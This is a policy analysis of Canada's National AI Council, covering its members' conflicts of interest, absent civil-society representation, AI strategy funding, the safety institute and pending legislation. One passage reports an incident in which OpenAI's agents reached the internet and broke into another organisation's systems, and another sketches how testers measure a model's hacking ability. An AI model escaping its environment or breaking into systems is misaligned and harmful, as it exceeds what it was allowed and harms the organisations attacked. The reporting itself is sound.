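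In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages someone's investments without telling them what it buys or sells. This works well for shares on a stock exchange, because the trustee can replace them within days and the owner soon no longer knows what they own. A stake in a venture capital firm's funds is much harder to sell. Pichette told MPs he didn't know whether Inovia still held shares in Cohere, but Cohere's announcement of its October round had named Inovia as an investor. Unless the trustee finds a buyer for the stake, Pichette can make a fair guess at what is in the trust.

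Handing matters that involve Cohere to a colleague is therefore the more important safeguard, but it has gaps too. A chief operating officer normally reports to the chief executive, and may hesitate to turn down a company the boss once championed. Decisions that don't name Cohere can also affect it, such as a contract for one of its rivals or a rule that favours Canadian language models. The council is more likely to discuss general questions, like that rule, than particular contracts. When it does, two of its members, Pichette and Jacobs, will have links to investors in Cohere.

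The question about Cohere also applies to the travel company Hopper and the financial company Wealthsimple, since Pichette led Inovia's investments in both. On December 3 his agency hired Wealthsimple's technology chief, Diederik van Liere, as its first chief product and technology officer (Blake, 2026, *Ottawa Taps Wealthsimple’s Tech Chief to Fix Federal Digital Services*). Wealthsimple is an obvious place to look for someone who can run a large online service, and the hire doesn't give the company a contract. But if the agency ever wanted to buy something from Wealthsimple, Pichette and van Liere might both have to stay out of the decision.

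The Conservative Party of Canada makes the cruder complaint that Carney gives jobs to Liberal insiders. It points out that Pichette donated $1,750, the legal maximum, to Carney's leadership campaign in early 2025. That is very little for a former finance chief of Google. The donation suggests that he liked Carney, but his record at Google explains the appointment better.

### The AI risk officials without a listed seat

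Pichette, an official whose job is to get the government to use more AI, holds the only ex officio seat. The Prime Minister's list of members includes neither the head of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced systems, nor the Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne.

They could still take part in other ways. The council is supposed to convene public servants, and its published mandate doesn't stop it from inviting officials who aren't members. Bengio can also bring the council the concerns of the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which he chairs and which ISED set up after launching the institute in November 2024. That isn't quite the same as having the institute's head at meetings to describe what government scientists are testing and what they lack the staff or computing power to test.

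Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, has a good reason to stay off the council. He reports to Parliament and investigates both companies and the government. He has opened investigations into OpenAI and the social media company X, and could one day have to investigate a system that Pichette's agency bought. If he had helped the prime minister plan the purchase, people would reasonably doubt his findings. He could give the council evidence in public without joining it.

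That excuse does not apply to the institute's head, who is a public servant in a department that already promotes AI. Giving the head an ex officio seat like Pichette's would be easy to justify.

Pichette may also become responsible for managing AI risk. Since 2019 a Treasury Board directive has required federal departments to assess the likely effects of automated systems that make or support decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. Riskier systems need stronger safeguards, including more human involvement. The new agency is taking over some of the Treasury Board Secretariat's functions, but the launch announcement didn't specify which. If they include responsibility for the directive, Pichette will be in charge of both speeding up the government's use of AI and enforcing a rule that sometimes slows it.

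## How the balance changes with the way members are counted, and who is missing

Carney's office released 13 names without sorting them into groups. *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI* (Kervin, 2026) describes a mix of researchers, executives, investors and public-sector leaders, which is fair but gives no proportions. Calculating proportions requires assigning each member to a group, and reasonable people will do that differently. Here are the same 13 people counted under six rules.

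| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Main current or last post | Four researchers or research leaders (Agrawal, Bengio, Hadfield, Pisano); three company executives or advisers (Fidler, Lamarre, Zatlyn); two investors (Graham, Jacobs); one former banker (Vachon); three from government (Pichette, Pitfield, Thomas) |
| Holds a university post | Four (Agrawal, Bengio, Fidler, Hadfield) |
| Works chiefly on AI safety or governance | Two (Bengio, Hadfield) |
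| Has run, co-founded or worked in an investment firm, or led a bank | Five (Agrawal, Graham, Jacobs, Pichette, Vachon) |
| Runs, chairs, works for or has a stake in a business or fund that could gain from AI | Nine (Agrawal, Fidler, Graham, Hadfield, Jacobs, Lamarre, Pichette, Vachon, Zatlyn) |
| Holds a seat reserved for a union, an Indigenous government or a community group | None |

### Members who fit more than one group

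By main post, six of the 13 members come from business and finance, one short of a majority. But four members could easily be classified differently. Fidler is still an associate professor, and Graham runs an investor that Parliament created to manage a public pension plan. Counting Fidler as a researcher and Graham as a public official leaves four members from business. Keeping both in business and adding Agrawal, who co-founded an investment firm, and Pichette, who had run a government agency for only a month when Carney launched the council, makes eight. The share from business could therefore be anywhere between 31 and 62 per cent.

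Two of the counts give four researchers, but the two groups of four are different. One includes Pisano, who leads a research institute but isn't a scientist, and the other includes Fidler, a scientist who runs a company.

The right counting rule depends on the question. Experience in finance is the more useful measure for judging whether the council understands why startups run out of money. Current ties are more useful for judging the risk of self-interested advice, although the row for current ties groups Hadfield's part-time research at Google with Jacobs's ownership of a venture capital firm, and these interests differ greatly in size.

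The safety count changes less. A looser count might add Pisano, who signed the 2023 pause letter, and Thomas, who knows about threats to national security, but that still makes only four of 13. The other nine aren't necessarily against safety measures, since most have said little about them in public.

### What a headcount cannot show

The council has no known voting procedure, so a majority of its members has no formal power. If Bengio persuades Carney, Carney can follow his advice even if the other twelve members object. Pitfield is one of 13 members, but he knows the prime minister far better than most of the others do. A count also doesn't show who attends, who prepares, or whose topics Carney puts on the agenda.

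The number of members from each background matters more if the council divides its work. If it drew lots to form a group of four, there would be a 46 per cent chance that the group included neither of the safety specialists, Bengio and Hadfield (330 of the 715 possible groups), and about a 10 per cent chance that it included none of the five members with a background in investment or banking.

Carney's staff would presumably choose more sensibly than that, and would put Bengio in any group on safety. But a group discussing government purchasing or data centres could easily include no one whose job is to think about how AI systems fail, while it would nearly always include someone who knows how investors think.

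### The AI by All letter

In October 2026 the campaign AI by All published *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, an open letter to Carney, Solomon, industry minister Mélanie Joly and the council's members. It comes with a 16-page visual analysis that maps the members by their main sectors and perspectives. The campaign found plenty of members with backgrounds in public office, universities, investment, consulting and the AI field itself, but none whom the government had clearly designated to speak for civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business such as charities, unions and rights groups. It added that the government's announcement identified no dedicated representation for Indigenous peoples, labour, disability communities, young people or equity-seeking communities (groups that face barriers to equal treatment).

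The finding covers only whether members were "designated" to represent these groups, so some members may still have a disability or belong to one of the other groups. Carney's office didn't designate a member for finance either. LawZero and Mila are non-profits, so under a strict reading of the definition, Bengio and Pisano could count as at least partly civil society. But neither institute exists to speak for people affected by AI systems, which is what the campaign wants.

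AI by All's stronger argument is that the council lacks knowledge it needs about the history of social policy, the effects of technology on young people's mental health, AI's environmental costs, and the way inequality becomes built into institutions. The gap on inequality is smaller than the letter suggests, because Agrawal can speak about jobs and incomes and Hadfield about institutions. The campaign seems to be right about mental health and the environment, since no member is known for work on either.

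The letter also links to research on automated decisions in Canada's immigration and refugee system, a good example of a subject where an outsider might contribute. An engineer can measure how often an automated system makes a mistake, but a lawyer who represents refugees knows what happens after one, including whether a client can find out why an application failed or appeal before the government deports them.

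It is less clear who is behind the letter. The campaign describes its signatories only in general terms, as organisations, advocates, academics, researchers and community leaders, and no list of names or organisers has been found. The campaign refers to an earlier open letter, *Canada's AI—Our Voices, Our Future*, as part of its own work, so some of the same people are probably involved in both. Without names, readers can still judge the arguments, but they can't tell how many people in the affected communities support them.

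### What the campaign wants

The campaign's first demand is to widen the council, with separate terms for Indigenous peoples. The campaign says they should take part "on a Nation-to-Nation basis", through a process designed with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments and organisations. It bases this on section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982, which recognises and affirms Aboriginal and treaty rights, and on the federal law that implements the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

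This requires more than giving an Indigenous expert a fourteenth seat, because Carney would choose that expert, who would have no authority to speak for any nation. If the federal government supported a data centre on land where a First Nation held treaty rights, it might also have a constitutional duty to consult that nation, and advice from one council member wouldn't fulfil that duty.

The campaign asks for "meaningful representation" for other groups: civil society, labour, disability communities, equity-seeking groups, youth, non-profits, independent media, human rights organisations and organisations that work directly with affected communities. One seat for each would bring the council to 22 members before any Indigenous representatives joined. Fewer seats could cover them because some categories overlap (a human rights organisation is usually also a non-profit), but someone would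 still have to choose which organisation represents a group such as youth.

*Canada's AI—Our Voices, Our Future* instead proposes a standing Civil Society and Communities Council with its own budget and joint accountability for the strategy. One campaigner among a dozen executives and professors might be easy to outnumber and useful for publicity. A separate council would avoid that problem and could pay for its own research. But ministers can ignore a separate council more easily than someone sitting across the table from the prime minister, which is presumably why the proposal includes joint accountability.

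Before the National Council existed, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, a union, argued that the government's earlier AI advisory committee included only scientific and business voices. It wanted seats for unions and community organisations. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA) made a similar objection to the AI Strategy Task Force, writing that the group was "heavily skewed towards industry" and that the public had just 30 days to comment. According to BCCLA (2026), more than 160 organisations and experts signed a letter of protest in October 2025.

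Not all of these critics would accept a seat. In a joint letter to Joly, published by BCCLA, the signatories refused to take part in the strategy consultation because they believed the government had already decided the outcome. A rights group offered a seat on the National Council would likewise have to weigh the chance to influence its advice against the risk of lending it respectability. Joining would be easier to justify if the council published its minutes and let members publish dissenting advice.

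### The separate groups for workers and artists

Carney's office wrote in its launch release that the council would "bring together public and private stakeholders". A stakeholder is someone with an interest in the outcome, so the government has to explain why a pension investor is a stakeholder in AI and a nurse isn't. No public reply from the office to AI by All has come to light. Officials could answer that advisers are there for what they know and shouldn't act as delegates for a group, which would be a respectable position if the office hadn't invited them as stakeholders.

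Officials could also point to other advisory bodies. In a story that BNN Bloomberg carried on October 5, The Canadian Press reported that the National Council was at least the fourth AI advisory group the Liberals had appointed, after groups on labour and culture.

The AI and Labour Advisory Council came out of meetings with union leaders in spring 2026. BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says* reports that Solomon wanted to stay in regular contact with them as the government developed its strategy. The group had held its first meeting by early October. According to the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), it includes representatives of 12 unions, along with Solomon, Secretary of State for Labour John Zerucelli, and Senator Hassan Yussuff, a former president of the Canadian Labour Congress.

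At that meeting, CUPE asked the government to strengthen Bill C-36, a federal privacy bill. It wanted the bill to:

- prohibit continuous surveillance of workers, and any monitoring on breaks, after hours or in places like washrooms
- ban facial recognition, emotion recognition and other biometric technology at work
- stop employers from leaving decisions about discipline or dismissal to an automated system

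It also wanted employers to notify and consult unions before they introduce AI, and better employment insurance for people who lose their jobs.

These proposals are much more specific than anything the members of the National Council are known to have proposed for workplaces, and they would cost some of those members' companies money. The bill's rules for workers apply in federally regulated industries such as banking and telecommunications, so they would cover Bell, which Vachon chairs. If the two councils never meet, Vachon could explain the employer's view to the prime minister's council and the unions could explain theirs to Solomon's without either having to answer the other.

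On November 19, Solomon and Marc Miller, the culture minister, announced the members of the newer culture group and held its first meeting. Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026) lists 12 people. BetaKit's *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture* (2026) reports 14, perhaps because it counts the two ministers. The members include people from the Directors Guild of Canada, Music Publishers Canada, the research lab of the video game company Ubisoft and an association of French-language book publishers. Jonathan Dewar comes from the First Nations Information Governance Centre, so the government has at least one AI adviser from an Indigenous organisation, though only for culture.

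Canadian Heritage gave an affiliation for every member and said they were chosen for their expertise and experience. It also said membership would rotate as new questions arose. Carney's office did none of this for the National Council, which has a much wider remit.

The separate groups give Ottawa a real answer to the charge that it doesn't listen to workers or artists. They may serve workers and artists better in some ways, because a union meeting with 11 other unions can discuss scheduling software in more detail than it could in a mixed group. But they don't address the complaint about who is present when the government discusses the whole strategy. Decisions about data centres, public money for companies and the speed of adoption will affect jobs, but nobody would naturally send them to a labour council. No union representative sits on the National Council, nor do any of the 12 people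 on the culture group's list, so ministers and public servants have to carry messages between the groups.

A modest remedy would be to let the labour and culture groups each choose one of their own members for the National Council. That would add two seats, and Carney would not have to pick a spokesperson for Canadian workers. It would not help disability groups or young people, who have no known comparable federal AI council.

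### Independent of whom?

The promise of "independent, practical advice" could mean that the members are independent of the AI industry, of the government, or of each other, and few of them are independent in all three senses.

Nine members have a current tie to a business or fund that could gain from AI. Of the other four, Bengio and Pisano lead institutes with federal funding, and Pitfield is a former aide to Carney who sits in Parliament. The fourth, Thomas, spent her career in the government she now advises. She has no business ties reported in coverage of the council, although she may have some. Several members also depend on others for investment. Graham's organisation invests in Jacobs's funds, and Jacobs's firm invests in Fidler's company.

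This sort of finding seems to me a better argument against the test than against the council, though critics such as Coleman take it as proof that the council is a sham.

A council that passed that test would exclude nearly everyone who has built an AI system, financed one or studied one with public money. Ottawa could reasonably prefer knowledgeable advisers with interests in the field to disinterested ones who know little about it. But then it can't rely on the choice of members to keep the advice honest, and needs rules about what they disclose and when they withdraw from discussions.

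### Which conflict rules apply

Federal law only partly covers the council. The Conflict of Interest Act applies to people based on how they got their posts, regardless of their influence. If cabinet had appointed the members through an order in council, a formal decision in the governor general's name, most of them would be public office holders under the Act. No such order has come to light. The Act also covers ministerial advisers, but only those who hold a position in a minister's office, and sitting on a council that the Privy Council Office supports probably doesn't qualify.

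Ministerial advisers generally have to give up outside jobs and directorships, and must sell their publicly traded shares or put them in a blind trust. Zatlyn would have to leave Cloudflare and Vachon would have to leave Bell, so Carney's office is very unlikely to have intended that status for them.

Appointment by cabinet would bring much milder rules. A part-time appointee with no annual salary mustn't use inside information for private gain and must stay out of matters where they have a conflict. But the Act doesn't require that person to report assets to the ethics commissioner or to declare a recusal publicly. Those duties apply to ministers, full-time appointees and some other office holders. So even if the Act covered the entire council, Canadians might never see a list of its members' assets.

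In September 2024, while he chaired Brookfield Asset Management, Carney himself agreed to lead a task force on economic growth for Justin Trudeau. The Liberal Party appointed him, not the government, and the Conservatives complained that this kept him outside the Act.

Two members have clearer obligations because of their other posts. Pitfield must follow the Senate's ethics code, which requires senators to disclose their interests to an ethics officer, who publishes a summary. Pichette is already dealing with the ethics commissioner over his investments. Carney's office may also have asked every member to sign a private agreement about conflicts and confidentiality. That would be sensible, but outsiders can't check whether it happened.

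The Lobbying Act requires people to register if they are paid to communicate with federal office holders about policies, grants or contracts, though companies' own employees have to register only when this work takes up enough of their time. A member who gives the council a personal opinion about data centres probably isn't lobbying, but they could well be lobbying if they ask a minister for a contract for their own company, and sitting on the council doesn't exempt them. The two may be hard to separate in practice, because the council has a role in arranging partnerships and a conversation that begins as advice could turn into a sales pitch.

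The Lobbying Act also seems to protect the members a little from hidden pressure. Its definition of a public office holder includes anyone appointed to a body by a minister, including the prime minister, so a lobbyist who wanted Hadfield to oppose a licensing scheme would probably have to register first. But lobbyists report individual meetings only with more senior office holders, such as ministers, senators and heads of departments, so a meeting with Pitfield would appear in the public registry but one with Hadfield probably wouldn't.

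Without a public register of interests, people rely on what critics find. Coleman repeats a claim, made in a video, that Lamarre sits on the board of Coveo, an AI company that has received $15 million in public money. Readers shouldn't have to trace that through a video and a newsletter. With a register on the council's web page, they could check the claim quickly and see when critics were wrong.

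### What the UN requires of its AI panel

Bengio is subject to written rules on a comparable UN body, a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him and the journalist Maria Ressa as its co-chairs. The UN General Assembly set out the panel's founding rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence for governments without recommending particular policies, whereas the National Council recommends what one government should do, so conflicts of interest on the National Council are, if anything, more pressing.

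| | UN panel | National Council |
|---|---|---|
| How members are chosen | Open call with published criteria; the General Assembly appoints | Carney names them; no published criteria |
| Term | Three years | Not published |
| Limits on membership | At most two people of one nationality or affiliation; no UN employees | None published |
| Conflicts of interest | Full disclosure at nomination and throughout the term | No rule published |

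Candidates for the UN panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, but the adopted rule doesn't require the UN to publish what members disclose. An earlier draft from June (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged disclosure, though it explicitly covered perceived conflicts as well as actual ones.

That omission has drawn criticism. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the UN panel's first report named its donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of members' interests. They argued that readers therefore had to take the panel's independence on trust, but stressed that the missing information wasn't evidence of industry capture.

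Tucker and colleagues compared how three other international bodies handle members' interests. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to follow the medicines agency in publishing each member's interests, and to add a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on when a member must step aside.

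In September the argument shifted from procedure to specific ties. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose systems it assesses. A tie to a donor is a weaker interest than shares in the company, and might not affect anyone's judgement. But the public learned about these ties from a newspaper, which made them look worse than they might have if the panel had declared them itself.

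Governments can have interests in such a body too. When the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

Some influences wouldn't appear on a disclosure form. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the panel's report gave most attention to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which some of its most prominent members also research. In October, three of these July critics developed the complaint in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), after the panel published a brief on an incident in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into another organisation's systems. They argued that the panel treated the break-in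 mainly as a fault in the model, when it should have concentrated on the company that built and tested it.

Both explanations can be true. A company can be careless in testing a model that also behaves in ways nobody intended, and the panel's brief discusses making companies pay for the damage. But the critics are right that a panel's specialists influence which explanation comes first. On the National Council, a similar incident might lead Bengio to ask how the agent had learned to behave that way, Hadfield to ask who had been responsible for checking it, and an investor to ask how new rules would affect Canadian startups. These are all legitimate questions, and a list of shareholdings would show only some of the reasons for asking them.

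Canada could copy the disclosure rule and improve on it. Members could publish their employers, directorships, funding from governments and companies, and significant investments, without revealing exact amounts. Venture capital investors might object that some of their holdings are confidential. They could name their funds publicly and give a full list of holdings to an official, who would tell them when to leave a discussion. Some candidates might turn down a seat on those terms, which would be a real loss, although most current members already disclose a good deal to boards, universities or regulators.

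The July critics followed their own advice. In a few lines at the foot of their article, Dignum disclosed that she had sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the editors of the site that published it disclosed a grant from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supports the panel.

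## What AI for All pays for and what Ottawa has decided since the appointments

Bengio and Hadfield, the safety and governance specialists, hold about 15 per cent of the council's seats. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets about 2 per cent of the new money in AI for All. The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres cost far more than researchers and because a government can cheaply impose safety requirements on companies by law, so its spending has to be considered alongside its legislation.

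### Where the new money goes

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026), the full text of AI for All, lists funding amounts for ten new or enlarged programmes. The amounts total $2.36 billion.

| Purpose | Programmes | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative ($500 million); first "AI mission", in health care ($200 million) | $700 million | 30% |
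| Computing | Compute Access Fund for smaller companies | $700 million | 30% |
| Company growth | Canadian Tech Growth Fund ($500 million); commercialisation at the national AI institutes ($130 million) | $630 million | 27% |
| Health data | Health Sector Data Space ($100 million); the hospital data platform VITAL ($100 million) | $200 million | 8% |
| Skills and culture | Coding lessons for schoolchildren ($30 million); Creative Technology Program ($50 million) | $80 million | 3% |
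| Safety | Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | 2% |

Some of these labels are debatable. For example, the regional initiative also helps companies bring products to market, so part of its money could count as company growth. But no reasonable relabelling would make the safety row much bigger.

The table has no row for research because the strategy gives no dollar figure for it, not even for the extra research chairs. Prime Minister Carney said in his launch speech that nearly $350 million would go to expanding the three institutes, doing more research and recruiting talent. The strategy's total is about $2.6 billion if that sum includes the $130 million for commercialisation, and about $2.7 billion if it doesn't.

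Skills spending is also larger than the table shows, because the government plans to create most of its 90,000 job opportunities for young people through existing programmes such as Canada Summer Jobs. A further $500 million for adoption comes from a Business Development Bank programme that helps small firms finance AI tools, and the firms will presumably have to repay much of it.

The safety money can be judged by Bengio and Hadfield's own standard, that at least a third of public AI research budgets should go to safety and ethics. The safety institute's $50 million is an eighth of the total when added to Carney's $350 million. If none of the $350 million goes to safety research, Canada would need to pay at least $125 million of the money promised to LawZero to reach a third. Canada's share of the LawZero money is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether Canada meets the standard.

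### Why the reported totals differ

BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* gives the total in its title, while AI Governance Tracker's summary, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, gives roughly $2 billion over five years. Both are probably rounding the same $2.36 billion. The five-year period is less certain because the government gives no period for most of the programmes, but a senior official told reporters that the government expected most of the results by 2031, which would fit.

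The 2024 federal budget committed a separate $2 billion to computing over five years, according to the OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026). The money was for attracting private investment in data centres, building public supercomputers and starting the Compute Access Fund. AI for All more than triples that fund, which originally had up to $300 million.

The 2025 budget then proposed $925.6 million for public AI infrastructure. *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage*, a Government of Canada briefing note for ministers, shows that Ottawa had already set aside $800 million of it. The three announcements add up to about $3.6 billion for computing, but if the $800 million came out of the 2024 commitment, as seems likely, the total is nearer $2.8 billion. The safety institute has received two commitments of $50 million each, so even by the lower estimate computing gets about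 28 times as much.

### Targets for growth and none for safety

The government wants 60 per cent of businesses to adopt AI by 2034. It also wants nearly $200 billion in added economic growth and up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031.

The growth figure doesn't seem to match the 3 per cent increase in GDP that the strategy equates it with. Canada's economy produces a little over $3 trillion a year, and 3 per cent of that is about $100 billion. Officials may have added up several years of gains, but they give no calculation, and the strategy itself sets no date for the target. The jobs figure is "up to" 250,000 in one passage and "over" 250,000 in another, and neither passage subtracts the jobs AI might eliminate. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* reports that Conservatives and independent experts found the document "very short on details."

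Adoption has the firmest baseline. Statistics Canada found that 12 per cent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and 14.5 per cent planned to do so by mid-2026. At that pace of 2.5 percentage points a year, about 35 per cent of businesses would use AI in 2034. Reaching 60 per cent by then would take more than 5 points a year. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster, so 60 per cent may still be possible.

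The government could also reach its target by counting adoption differently. The target is for 60 per cent of businesses to have "adopted AI tools", which sounds easier than using AI to produce goods or services. Nearly half of small-business owners have already experimented with generative AI. If a bakery counts as an adopter because its owner drafts emails with a chatbot, Canada may already be most of the way to 60 per cent.

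The strategy has nothing comparable for safety. It includes plans to label AI-generated content, certify trustworthy products and test models, but sets no number of models to test and no deadline for testing them. Ha (2026) made a similar complaint on launch day in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*.

The government reports that Canada ranks 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems, and that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It could have based a target on these figures, but a trust target would be a poor substitute for a safety target, because a good advertising campaign might raise trust without making any system safer. A more useful target might be to test every widely used advanced model within 60 days of its release and publish the results. A deadline would encourage quick, shallow tests, but the government's adoption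 target has the same weakness.

### What the Canadian AI Safety Institute can do

The 2024 budget provided $50 million to set up the institute. AI for All adds $50 million for the institute to track emerging risks, do technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations" of AI models. If the new money lasts five years, it would pay for 40 researchers at $10 million a year, assuming each costs $250,000 a year in salary, computing and overheads.

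The institute's access to models may matter more than its budget. To find out how well a new model can hack, its staff could build a copy of a company's network, tell the model to break in, and count how often it succeeds with the model's safeguards on and off. If they do this before the model's release, the developer can fix what they find, but once the model is on sale, they can only measure a risk that Canadians already face. They can't test a developer's unreleased internal models at all unless the developer lets them.

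No known public record gives the institute the power to make a company hand over a model or delay its release. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's web page *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes the institute only as part of a plan to support safe and responsible AI. AI for All commits the government to work "proactively" with the leading AI companies, which suggests that the companies' cooperation would be voluntary.

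Cooperation can get a lot done while companies want good relations with Ottawa, but it works least well with a company in a hurry. The columnist Andrew Coyne, whom Hislop cites, warned that competition can push technology companies to release products without adequate safeguards, and argued that the public shouldn't have to rely on their goodwill. Publicity may be the institute's best way to influence companies for now, especially if Pichette's agency declined to buy models that did badly in its tests.

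### The law that failed and the bills that followed

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have given the government some of the missing powers. The Trudeau government introduced it in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm, and the minister could have ordered them to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Critics objected that the bill left the definition of "high-impact" largely to later regulations, and that the industry minister would both promote AI and regulate it.

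The bill died in January 2025, when Trudeau ended the parliamentary session. That September, Solomon said the government was planning new privacy legislation but would not revive the AI law wholesale (Hemmadi, 2025, *Canada launches a new task force to update its AI strategy*).

The government returned to the privacy half first. On June 15, 2026, eleven days after the launch of AI for All, Solomon introduced Bill C-36, which would replace Canada's 25-year-old privacy law for businesses. The bill includes protections for children's data and rights against automated decisions, according to *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) by Parliament Audit, a project that tracks votes in Parliament. Parliament Audit puts the maximum fine at $25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, while Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament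 returns* (2026) puts it at $10 million or 3 per cent. Both may be right, because Bill C-27 had a lower penalty for breaches the privacy regulator dealt with and a higher one for offences that went to court, and the new bill probably does the same. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the two maximums would be $60 million and $100 million.

In June, the government also announced a Safe Social Media Act, which covers AI chatbots as well as social media. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would enforce both laws. *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the commission could issue binding orders, compel audits and impose fines. Some critics think its mandate is too broad, and others worry that the laws will increase surveillance.

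Bill C-36 had not passed by November 6, and no report has surfaced that either measure had become law by early December. The government has said the commission could take 18 months to set up, and Parliament Audit reports that the privacy law isn't expected to take effect until about 2030.

Even then there would be a gap. Bill C-36 should give rights to someone whose bank uses software to refuse them a mortgage, and the Safe Social Media Act should apply when a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt herself. But neither measure is known to require a developer to test beforehand whether its AI agent could break into a water utility, though the police can investigate after a break-in. The failed Act might have required such testing, depending on what the regulations said.

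The strategy's Canada Trusted AI Certification programme slightly resembles Hadfield's ideas, since independent certifiers could become private regulators like those she describes. But oversight is compulsory in her scheme, and nothing in the strategy suggests that certification will be, so a company that expects to fail could choose not to apply.

### Decisions since October 2

The government has made several decisions about AI since Carney launched the council. Most of them began earlier.

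| Date in 2026 | Decision | Where it began |
|---|---|---|
| October 29 | Investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere | Talks before Pichette took his government job in September |
| November 5 | Help for Canadian AI companies to get 500 megawatts of computing | June plan to attract private money to Canadian data centres |
| November 5 | Tax incentive for investment in startups | June promise to study ways of getting investors to put their gains into new AI companies |
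| November 5 | $176.3 million over five years for the new digital regulator | Government announcement in June |
| November 5 | $1 billion Government Transformation Fund | Digital Transformation Canada, launched in September |
| November 19 | Members named to the AI council on culture | Press reports of a culture group by October 5 |

The plan to merge the two federal business lenders, EDC and BDC, also dates from November, but its origin is less clear. Later that month, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada to make announcement on AI compute* (2026) advertised an announcement by Solomon about helping Canadian companies build and scale AI. No record of what he announced has been found.

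No known source links any of these decisions to the National Council. This proves little, because the council has published no minutes and ministers don't often credit their advisers. The dates are better evidence, because Carney's government launched the council 34 days before it presented its budget, when officials would already have settled most of the budget's contents. Members could have influenced some details, but they can't have started policies that Ottawa had announced in June.

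Ottawa's $1.6 billion investment in Cohere is more than three times the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which the government had presented as its way of buying stakes in promising AI companies, and about nine times the new regulator's five-year budget. The investment and the regulator's budget aren't quite comparable, because Ottawa might sell its Cohere shares at a profit but won't recover the regulator's salaries. It could also lose most of the investment.

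The Transformation Fund is in tension with the government's promise, in AI for All, of technology that helps workers and doesn't displace them. Pringle reports that the government will spend the $1 billion on AI in its departments while it remains on pace to shrink the public service by 10 per cent by 2029. It could keep its promise and still make the cuts if it cut jobs mainly as people retired, but public servants have reason to ask which jobs it expects AI to do.

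### How the 500-megawatt pledge would work

The computing pledge deals with a problem that small companies can't easily solve on their own. A developer needs a large loan to build a data centre, and the lender wants customers who are certain to pay for years. A startup with 18 months of cash can't convincingly sign a contract that long, so the developer sells its capacity to a big foreign technology company that can. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," Ali Asaria of the startup Transformer Lab told BetaKit.

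Ottawa plans to use offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to buy a product, and backstops, in which the government covers the loss if the buyer can't pay. It appears likely to group startups and guarantee their combined purchases, according to Nichols (2026) in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*. The details are not yet final.

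Suppose ten startups agree to rent $100 million worth of computing a year for five years, and Ottawa guarantees the contract. If all ten survive, the guarantee costs taxpayers nothing. If three fail and the others can pay only $70 million, Ottawa pays the remaining $30 million a year or finds another tenant. The lender gets its money either way, so it is willing to finance the building. (The figures are invented.)

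The guarantee looks cheap while demand is high, because another tenant would quickly take any unused space. It would become expensive if demand for AI fell sharply, because many startups would fail at once, when replacement tenants would be hardest to find.

Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity, and the strategy estimates that commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts by 2030. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, called the target of 500 more megawatts reasonable because it would be a lot today but perhaps only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

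Vachon's company, Bell, could sell this computing, and startups backed by Jacobs's or Agrawal's firm could buy it, so the government would be wise to settle the terms of its guarantees without involving any of the three.

### Three readings of the appointments

Carney hasn't explained why he chose these 13 people. He may have wanted to put growth first, to let people who worry about safety reach him directly, or mainly to have trusted people help him coordinate departments. Each explanation would lead us to expect different actions from his government.

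If growth comes first, most of the money should go to companies and computing, and rules for AI developers should be few or slow to arrive. The record fits this well. More than four-fifths of the new money in the strategy is for adoption, computing and company growth, and the Cohere investment tilts spending further in that direction. No bill on the safety of advanced models has replaced the one that failed.

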